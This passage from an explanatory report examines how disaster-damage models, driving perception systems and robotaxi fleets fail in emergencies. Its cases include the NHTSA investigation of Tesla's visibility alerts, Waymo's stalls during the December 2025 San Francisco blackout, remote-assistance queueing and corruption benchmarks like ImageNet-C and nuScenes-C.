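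The comparison favoured the specialised models, because they had trained on other images of the same 15 disasters. Gupta and colleagues also tested SIREN and the satellite-image models on three disasters outside their training data, Hurricane Ian and the two large Los Angeles fires of 2025. SIREN's errors were 8 to 44% lower than those of the best alternative. That test did not include Claude or GPT-6.1 Sol, whose lack of specialised training would have mattered less there, so it is still unclear whether general models have an advantage on new disasters.

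Other evidence is weaker. *GeBDA* (2026) adapted a general vision-language model to find buildings and grade their damage. Its map of the 2023 Maui wildfire, which was not in the training data, looked similar to the official assessment, but the comparison was made by eye and gave no error rate. Tehrani (2026) notes in *DisasterInsight* that most tests of vision-language models on satellite images use questions about whole scenes, which reveal little about performance on individual buildings.

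### A few labels from the new disaster

Better training recovers only a little of the loss without data from the new disaster. Shibli and colleagues tried several ways to make a model's features less specific to the disasters it was trained on. The best method raised balanced accuracy on new disasters from 0.638 to 0.664 on xBD and from 0.568 to 0.594 on BRIGHT, recovering about 15% and 10% of the loss.

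Unlabelled images of the new disaster may help more. The winner of the BRIGHT Challenge ran its model on the test images, kept the high-confidence predictions that were plausible for that type of disaster, and retrained the model on them as if they were correct. This and a step that combined several models raised its score from 0.11 to 0.18, but retraining on a model's predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

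HASTE takes the most direct approach, training a small model for each disaster. An analyst labels some damaged and intact buildings in the new images, and the model learns from these labels to grade the rest. In one version, a large vision model turns each building into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier trains on those numbers and the analyst's labels within seconds.

Robinson and colleagues tested this version on xBD. They measured the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen damaged building a higher damage score than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 1% of the labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best classifiers scored 0.84. With 10% they scored 0.91, and with half the labels 0.92. A conventional network trained on all the labels from every disaster scored 0.88. A few dozen local labels therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement over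 guessing that half the labels did.

This is strong evidence that the images usually contain enough information and that much of the difficulty comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the new disaster. But the experiment doesn't include a score for a model given no labels from that disaster, so it can't show how much of the original drop in performance the labels remove. xBD's images also line up with building outlines better than the images in most real responses do.

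Retraining can be fast enough. HASTE's slower version, which trains a model on outlines the analyst draws, takes one to two hours per round. During the 2023 Maui wildfire, satellite images of Lahaina became available at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and the team delivered its map by 1 p.m. The map marked 99% of the damaged buildings in a validation sample, and 96% of the buildings it marked as damaged were damaged. But burnt-out houses are among the easier kinds of damage to recognise from above. After Hurricane Melissa, similar models found between 76% and 96% of the damaged buildings in three areas, and between 71% and 91% of the buildings they marked as damaged were damaged. Analysts checked those results against the images, not on the ground, and only for buildings that cloud didn't hide.

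Without a model, experts or volunteers usually inspect the images, which takes hours or days and is difficult to do for every building in a large city. A locally trained model can be useful without matching an expert on each house, as long as it directs people to the worst-hit streets sooner. Someone still has to label buildings and check the results during the response.

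## Can a perception system tell that it can no longer see?

At Dekle Beach, the damage model graded the shrunken drone images like any others, but the researchers had time to check the results and withhold them. A car at motorway speed acts on its perception system's output within a fraction of a second. If its software could detect that the sensors were no longer supplying enough information, the car could slow down, stop or hand over to a person, and a high miss rate in smoke would matter much less.

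Engineers can check whether a perception system can still see by using the detector's confidence scores, how much an input differs from the training data, or measurements of the sensors themselves.

### Confidence under distribution shift

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. To measure this, engineers run it on labelled images, group its detections by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. Of 1,000 detections with scores near 0.9, about 900 should be correct. If only 700 are, the detector is overconfident.

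A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities. If the raw score for "truck" is 3 points higher than the score for "background", the only alternative, the network's confidence in "truck" is 95%. Dividing by 1.5 shrinks the gap to 2 points and the confidence to 88%. Engineers choose the number that works best on a set of labelled images, so the correction may not suit other kinds of images.

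*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers' uncertainty estimates can fail badly on degraded images. The study tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on ordinary photographs altered with noise, blur, artificial fog and other effects at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the alterations got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered photographs but poorly on heavily altered ones. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, held up best, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

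*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer designs were better calibrated and lost less of their calibration under shift. Both papers tested classifiers, which label a whole image, so their results may not carry over to detectors, which have to find each object.

Recent tests of detectors have had mixed results. In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, confidence fell when flashing lights disturbed the image, which is what a warning system needs, but a standard detection threshold would keep that drop from reaching the planning software. In Lee's tests on a foggy track, the lidar detector's scores did not indicate when it was wrong. The triage robots that Rusiecki and colleagues tested often declined to answer, but fewer than half of the answers they gave were correct.

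Better calibration also can't help with objects that the detector misses entirely, because they get no confidence score. The detector can return an empty list of objects for either an empty road or a road hidden by fog.

Averages can also hide poor calibration in emergencies. Suppose a detector always reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time in ordinary operation but 50% of the time in emergencies. If 0.1% of its detections occur in emergencies, it is right 89.96% of the time overall and appears almost perfectly calibrated.

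### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to tell whether an input resembles the training data, regardless of what the detector reports. One common method uses features, the numbers a network computes from an image before it decides on a label. Engineers record the features of the training images and measure the distance from each new image's features to the nearest recorded ones. They set a limit that most ordinary images, often 95%, fall within, and treat anything beyond it as unfamiliar. At that setting, 5% of ordinary frames are wrongly flagged, which at ten frames a second is one every two seconds on average. A looser limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images.

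*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better limit won't solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. Similarly, a detector that recognises lorries by their large flat sides might compute nearly the same features for a collapsed wall. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models, more data and extra training on unusual images did not eliminate this problem.

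Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable an image is, without using any categories. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. Moving every pixel closer to mid-grey also raised an image's estimated probability. Fog and smoke have much the same effect on an image, so an alarm that sounds when an image seems improbable could become less likely to sound as the view gets worse. Later methods correct for some of this, but they need testing on real smoke.

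Even a perfect test of whether an image is familiar would not show whether the detector is accurate on it. A newly painted bus is unfamiliar but easy to detect, while images of unlit streets during a power cut could each pass the test even though the detector missed people in them. Software could look for a rise in dark street images by comparing the mix of images over several minutes with the usual mix, but a car might reach a hazard before the software had enough images.

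### Measuring the view directly

Degradation detection can avoid some of these problems by measuring signal quality. The extinction law gives one way to do this in fog. Suppose lane markings 10 metres ahead have a contrast of 0.40 with the road, and identical markings 30 metres ahead have a contrast of 0.20. The contrast has halved over 20 metres, so the extinction coefficient *s* is ln 2 / 20, or about 0.035 per metre. Visibility is 3/*s*, or about 87 metres. The car can then compare that with its stopping distance.

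This calculation assumes that the markings are equally worn and lit and that the fog is uniform. These assumptions fail when headlights light the markings unevenly, or when a plume of smoke 50 metres ahead leaves the air over the nearer markings clear. Low sun causes a different problem, because it can wash out the part of the image that contains the car ahead while leaving the lane markings sharp.

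Dirt on a lens is easier to recognise while a vehicle is moving, because the scene moves across the image and the dirt doesn't. Software can mark any patch that stays the same for several seconds. It has less evidence when the vehicle is stationary or when a thin film blurs the whole picture evenly. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that condensation forms inside Teslas' camera housings and that the cars sometimes fail to detect it, but gives no figures.

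A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings. If radar repeatedly reports a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera software reports none, one of them is wrong, but the comparison alone can't show which. Some disagreement is also normal, because radar picks up echoes from bridges and signs. The comparison is most useful when the sensors have different weaknesses, since two cameras facing the same fog will both report an empty road.

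Direct measurements work best for faults that engineers anticipated. Checking the centimetres per pixel would have caught the Dekle Beach problem before the model ran. A check that is itself a neural network, trained on examples of fog, glare and dirt, can also suffer from distribution shift and may not recognise steam or soot.

### Most alarms would be false

When a condition is rare, even an accurate alarm for it can be false most of the times it goes off. Suppose that 0.1% of frames are degraded, and that an alarm catches 95% of those but also goes off on 1% of good frames. In a million frames, 1,000 are degraded, and the alarm catches 950 of them. It also goes off on 9,990 of the 999,000 good frames. That makes 10,940 alarms, of which 950, or about one in twelve, are real.

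Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive. If it then caught 60% of the degraded frames and went off on 0.05% of the good ones, more than half of all alarms would be real, but the system would miss 400 degraded frames instead of 50. Requiring the alarm condition to last for several frames works better when false alarms are brief and unrelated to one another, since real fog lasts much longer than half a second. It helps less when the cause of a false alarm also persists, such as a pale wall that fills the view or a low sun that the cameras can handle.

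The same alarm, with the same settings, is far more trustworthy in an emergency. Inside a burning building where half the frames are degraded, 99% of its warnings would be correct. But a driver who had learned to ignore it on ordinary trips might still ignore it in an emergency. One remedy is to make the alarm more sensitive when outside information, such as a fire call or a weather warning, makes degradation more likely.

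False alarms do more harm if the car brakes in response. NHTSA had received 99 complaints about Teslas braking unexpectedly by the end of 2021 and 314 by mid-February 2022, when it opened an inquiry. The inquiry covered 695,000 cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's closing file, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints, about one for every 590 cars. These complaints are about unexpected braking in general, not visibility alarms, but they explain why a carmaker would be reluctant to make any automatic braking system more cautious.

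### How early a warning has to come

If a person must take over, the warning has to leave them enough time to look up, understand the situation and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower. Drivers also still have to complete their response after they touch the wheel or brake.

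The table uses that average for a car at 65 mph (29 metres per second) that has to stop for a stationary vehicle. It assumes a dry road and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises that the view is degraded | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver takes over | 2.7 s | 78 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.2 s | 60 m |
| Total | 7.4 s | 153 m |

A warning one second before impact comes when the obstacle is only 29 metres away, so the driver will usually hit it before touching the brake.

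In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a warning issued as soon as an obstacle came into view would still be too late, so the software has to respond to the fog itself. If the car slowed to about 47 mph when it entered the fog, the same three stages would fit within 100 metres. A system can gain time by slowing the car as soon as it detects that its perception may be unreliable, without waiting for the driver, though a car that slows sharply in fog may be hit from behind.

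The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, which covers cars whose drivers may stop watching the road, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 65 mph, the car travels 290 metres in that time. Driver-assistance systems like Tesla's have no such allowance, because the driver is supposed to be watching. A driverless car can't hand over to anyone on board, so it must stop somewhere safe or ask remote staff for help, and they may be dealing with many other cars.

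### The Tesla visibility investigation

The main evidence from real roads concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that also works on city streets. When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when their view was degraded. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in poor visibility since October 2024, when it opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian.

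NHTSA's investigation narrowed from how well FSD drives in poor visibility to whether it can detect that it should no longer drive. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the suspected defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the suspected defect was a failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver.

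The upgraded case covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions with late or missing warnings. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. (The agency's wording leaves it unclear how many of the nine this describes.)

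The detector and the alarm therefore failed together in at least some crashes, which is the most dangerous combination. Joint failure may also be likely, since both depend on the same camera images. But a list of crashes can't show how often the alarm fails, because when it warns the driver in time, there is usually no crash to investigate. The list may also be incomplete, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The agency was examining six more incidents that might be related.

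NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" conditions. The investigation is therefore evidence about perception systems that keep operating without detecting that their view has degraded, not about emergencies in particular. Fire smoke could cause the same failure, but none of the published findings concern a fire.

Drivers who could see the fog for themselves still needed an alert, partly because a driver's view and a camera's view can differ. Sunlight that washes out a camera image may only make a person squint, and someone who can still make out the road has little reason to suspect that the car can't detect it. NHTSA also thought that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions. Tesla leaves much of FSD's operational design domain to the driver's judgement, and its advertising hasn't made that judgement easier. NHTSA asked the company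 to justify statements including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

### Tesla's changes and its defence

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

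According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation that glare causes. If this means using the camera's raw readings before software turns them into a picture, it could preserve detail that the processing discards. But it could not recover detail where light had saturated the sensor, or restore contrast lost in fog or dust.

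FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports Tesla's general position that FSD requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. This fairly describes the driver's legal role, but as a safety argument it depends on drivers noticing problems in time, which warnings are supposed to help them do.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also defended using cameras alone. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cars would be safer without it. This is a serious argument about ordinary car radar, whose stray echoes can cause false braking, but it is weakest in fog and dust, which hardly affect radar. Musk also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better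 than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla, replies that such radars are now widely available.

The article takes its title from "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave to NHTSA. The agency says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. The title suggests that, but the document isn't public and could equally describe a few selected cases or one engineer's proposal.

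### What NHTSA has asked for

The agency's latest detailed request, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), went to Tesla on 2 July. It asks for nearly every quantity needed to judge an alarm of this kind. Tesla must provide the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the software recognises it, then the times to the alert and to FSD switching off. It must also supply the software's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, its alarm thresholds, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. (The letter also requests detection distances in fog and smoke.)

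Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert might be sensible if most alerts were false, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that is usually wrong. But a driver looking away from the screen, who needs the warning most, will miss a silent yellow message.

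Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. According to Electrek, the agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its reply confidential, so the alarm's miss rate may never become public even if the agency obtains it.

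## Do the backups fail at the same time?

A Tesla's visibility alarm depends on the same cameras as its detector, so fog or glare can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once. A driverless car has many backups, including extra sensors, remote staff who respond to its requests for guidance, and police officers or firefighters who can move it by hand. These backups are much less useful if the emergency that causes the first failure also disables them.

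### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable both. Those causes disable both sensors 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each sensor, also coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or 11 times the rate for independent sensors. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared causes would still disable all three 0.1% of the time.

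Even 0.11% is an average over all conditions. If the shared cause is smoke, and smoke is present 0.1% of the time, the pair fails every time there is smoke and almost never otherwise. Tests in clear air would miss almost all of these failures. Real cameras and lidars come close to this pattern. In the Austrian tunnel fire, they lost their targets at similar distances, while radar and thermal cameras mostly kept working. But even sensors that rely on different physics can fail together if engineers train the software for both on the same uneventful drives, because an overturned lorry could then be unfamiliar to both models.

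An earthquake or a severe storm can disable backups that have no parts in common. It can cut the power to traffic lights and phone masts, whose batteries may last only a few hours. Rubble and fallen bridges make the car's map wrong, so the car needs more help from remote staff when the radio link to them is becoming unreliable. Rescue robots in competitions had similar trouble with radio. Suppose a company estimates that the network, the map and adequate remote help each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures were independent, all three would happen together on one day in a billion. If an earthquake that disables all three happens once in 30 years, they fail together on about one day in 11,000.

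A fleet can also fail together without any emergency, because its cars share software and servers. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

### The San Francisco blackout

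On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first explanation of the day's events, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

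At some of these junctions, the car asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for a reply. In formal answers to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they were and added to the traffic jams. Waymo had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the remaining cars or call them back.

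Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, an average of about two per car. Waymo says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals.

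The city's findings are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which describes three cases in which Waymos held up emergency crews:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the substation had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

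The city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling driverless-car companies to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire. Such messages do little good if a car in the area is waiting for permission to move. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders that afternoon and evening, one of which lasted 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that had delayed its cars. The people who could move a stalled car by hand were also unusually busy, with about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day and 58% more calls for the fire department. The substation fire therefore increased the need for every backup and made each one slower or harder to use.

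The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says this is an undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. It also says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

### Waymo's fix

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller. Its lawyer said at a January hearing that the protocol had a "bias" towards asking and had worked in smaller outages (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). The company has since added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. A Waymo director told city supervisors in March that the company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during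 December power outage*, 2026).

This should prevent the same backlog if Waymo marks the region quickly, but it applies only to dark traffic lights. It also removes a human check that could sometimes help. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and Waymo later had to recall its cars because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Waymos were caught in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides that let emergency crews move the cars reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026)). Because a crowd caused the gridlock rather than a blackout, the episode doesn't show whether the December fix works, but it does suggest that other backups still had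 problems.

### Was the driving software at fault?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the blackout appeared to expose an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In his view, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble.

Much of the evidence supports him. The cars generally recognised the dark signals, so this was not mainly a failure of perception. Waymo's managers also had some warning. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, according to SFMTA. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended service more than three and a half hours after the crew was blocked at the substation. It told supervisors that it had kept going so passengers could finish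 their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reports. An earlier suspension would have helped, but the cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to return to their depots.

However, Koopman's distinction leaves out the decision to make a car wait in a traffic lane until someone answers. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car does this where a human driver would not, it arguably isn't "level 4", the industry's category for cars that need no human to take over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe if remote staff never reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waiting at a junction may lower a car's own risk of a crash, but it can raise the risk for a patient in an ambulance behind it.

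William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to act without checking with staff. Whether that would have been safe depends on how often staff told a car to wait, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include. But Waymo's remedy is close to what Riggs suggested, and it changes how the cars behave as well as how the company manages them. The management and the driving software therefore both contributed to the jams, because the software's caution worked only while staff could reply quickly.

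### How a queue gets out of control

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In its reply to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it bases staffing on the trips and mileage it expects in each city at each time of day. That works if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout many need help at once.

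The real queue for remote help cannot be reconstructed from public figures. Seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows how a backlog could form. Its 12 remote staff can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 720 in total. On a normal day the cars make 500 requests an hour, and the staff keep up. If a blackout raises demand to 4,000 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 3,280 an hour, or about 55 a minute.

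The backlog grows more slowly as cars get stuck, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If each moving car makes four requests an hour, the backlog levels off when only 180 cars are moving, since they make the 720 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The other 820 cars are stuck, and each waits about 68 minutes for a reply. More than 700 are already stuck after half an hour.

Doubling the staff to 24 would still leave 640 cars stuck, and keeping up with the full demand would take 67 people. Cutting requests by five sixths would let the original 12 cope, so telling every car about a blackout can be more effective than hiring more staff. Acting quickly also matters, because even if the power came back and each moving car returned to its normal rate of requests, the staff would still need about two hours to clear the backlog. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and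 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, and a leftover backlog may be part of the reason.

A real queue could be worse than this, because stuck cars block others, which may then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. The queue could also be milder, since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Waymo spreads its remote staff over four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. This protects Waymo if one site loses power, but not if a surge in requests overloads all four.

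### Handing the hardest moments to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem with human backups in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to watch the machine and do whatever couldn't be automated, which tends to be the hardest part. The operators' skills fade because they rarely use them, and they know less about what the plant is doing than someone who has been controlling it throughout. At the time, operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over from a failing machine doesn't have that time.

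Operators therefore need more training as automation becomes more reliable, because they get less practice on the job. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, including on simulators, but pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

Waymo's remote staff fit Bainbridge's description in some ways. They answer requests from cars they have not been following, usually within seconds, and then switch to another car. They get plenty of practice, because cars send requests even when they could proceed without help, but the questions are mostly easy. For emergencies on fast roads, Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The blackout fix also has a drawback of the kind she described, since staff who answer fewer questions about dark signals will have less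 experience of them when a difficult one comes up.

Remote staff can also give wrong answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after acting on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car didn't reject the advice, although companies say their cars reject dangerous advice. The office also criticises the longer signal delay to Waymo's overseas staff, which is 250 milliseconds compared with 150 for staff in the US. The extra tenth of a second would matter if they steered the cars, but it is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

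Drivers inside a car are already at the scene, but they may have stopped paying attention, and the warning may come too late for them to act. Firefighters have the least practice. According to SFMTA, they first try to direct a stalled car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and move the car themselves if the company can't. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders, but a firefighter who took the course a year ago may have to remember these steps at a fire.

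### Backups that fail separately

A backup is most useful if it still works after the event that disables the main system. To find out whether it does, engineers have to test both systems together, with as many cars and requests as a real emergency would involve.

| Backup | Shared cause of failure | Alternative | Test under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar behind a camera | Smoke blocks both | Radar or a thermal camera | Count joint failures in the same smoke |
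| Confirmation by remote staff | A blackout makes all cars ask at once | One message to every car in the area | Replay a blackout to a whole simulated fleet |
| Radio link to staff | A storm or earthquake cuts it | Cars that leave the lane without a reply | Cut the link to many cars at once on a closed course |
| Hotline for emergency crews | The same surge delays cars and calls | Separate hotline staff | Have dispatchers call during a simulated surge |
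| Depots | They lose power along with the traffic lights | Backup power and agreed parking places | Recall the fleet with the depots' mains power off |

Some of these alternatives bring new risks. A wrong message sent to every car would mislead the whole fleet at once, so the simulated blackout should include false and late messages. Pulling over without a reply is easier on a freeway with a wide shoulder than on a city street lined with parked cars. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This could clear a blocked street, but only while the radio link works.

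A human driver on board is a backup that needs neither a radio link nor the power grid. Elon Musk said the blackout did not affect Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco, but those cars had human drivers. Most companies are trying to remove that backup because of its cost.

Load tests need to go well beyond normal demand. In the invented fleet, waits would be short at 600 requests an hour, but at 800 a backlog would keep growing for some time. Testing a single car at a dark signal would not show how the system handles either load. Engineers should raise the number of requests until replies begin to slow, then compare that number with what a blackout or an earthquake could produce.

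SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Companies would have to test these plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman would both require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman also wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

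A tabletop exercise can show whether a plan makes sense, but not how long a dispatcher would wait on hold, which only live calls can measure. The pass mark should depend on the longest waits as well as the average. The city's 31 calls during the blackout took two hours and 36 minutes, an average of five minutes each, but one lasted 53 minutes.

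## Which existing tests reproduce emergency conditions?

Simulated blackouts and live calls can show whether a fleet's staff and hotlines could handle an emergency. Testing perception requires reproducing what the sensors would face, such as smoke, darkness, glare and damaged objects. Engineers usually simulate these conditions on a computer, which is cheap and easy to repeat. Some laboratories can surround real sensors with fog or rain. Tests in smoke from a real fire are rare, and most have been one-off experiments like the one in the Austrian tunnel.

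### Weather added by formula

A program can add fog to a labelled photograph taken in clear weather. The labels remain correct, so researchers can measure a model's accuracy on the same scene with and without the fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made this a standard method with ImageNet-C. It contains photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing image classifiers, altered with 15 types of "corruption", including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths. A model's score on each corruption is its total errors across the five strengths, divided by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a newer network, made 66% as many errors as AlexNet in fog and 77% as many on average across the 15 types. But it was also more accurate on unaltered photographs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich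 found that corruption reduced the accuracy of newer networks by almost as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern blended into the picture, regardless of how far away each object is. Real fog removes more contrast from distant objects. At the density Lee measured on the Korean test track, an object 10 metres away keeps about 12% of its contrast, and one 30 metres away keeps about 0.2%. ImageNet-C can therefore test whether a classifier tolerates haze, but not how close a car must get before its detector finds a pedestrian.

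*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to camera images and lidar scans from three driving datasets. Its 27 corruptions include four kinds of weather, sensor faults, distorted objects and misaligned sensors. The table gives the mean average precision, out of 100, of three detectors on nuScenes-C, one of the resulting benchmarks.

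| Condition | Camera only (BEVFormer) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |

Here, combining the two sensors helped in every condition, but on KITTI-C, another of the benchmarks, it hurt in fog. The best lidar-only detector fell from 84 to 79, while two detectors that also used a camera fell from above 80 to below 45. Dong and colleagues explain that bad images can make a combined system less accurate even when its lidar data are still usable. This would be a serious weakness in an emergency, but the test may exaggerate it. Dong and colleagues added fog to the lidar scans with a physical model and to the pictures with ordinary image effects, so the two sensors may not have received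 equally dense fog.

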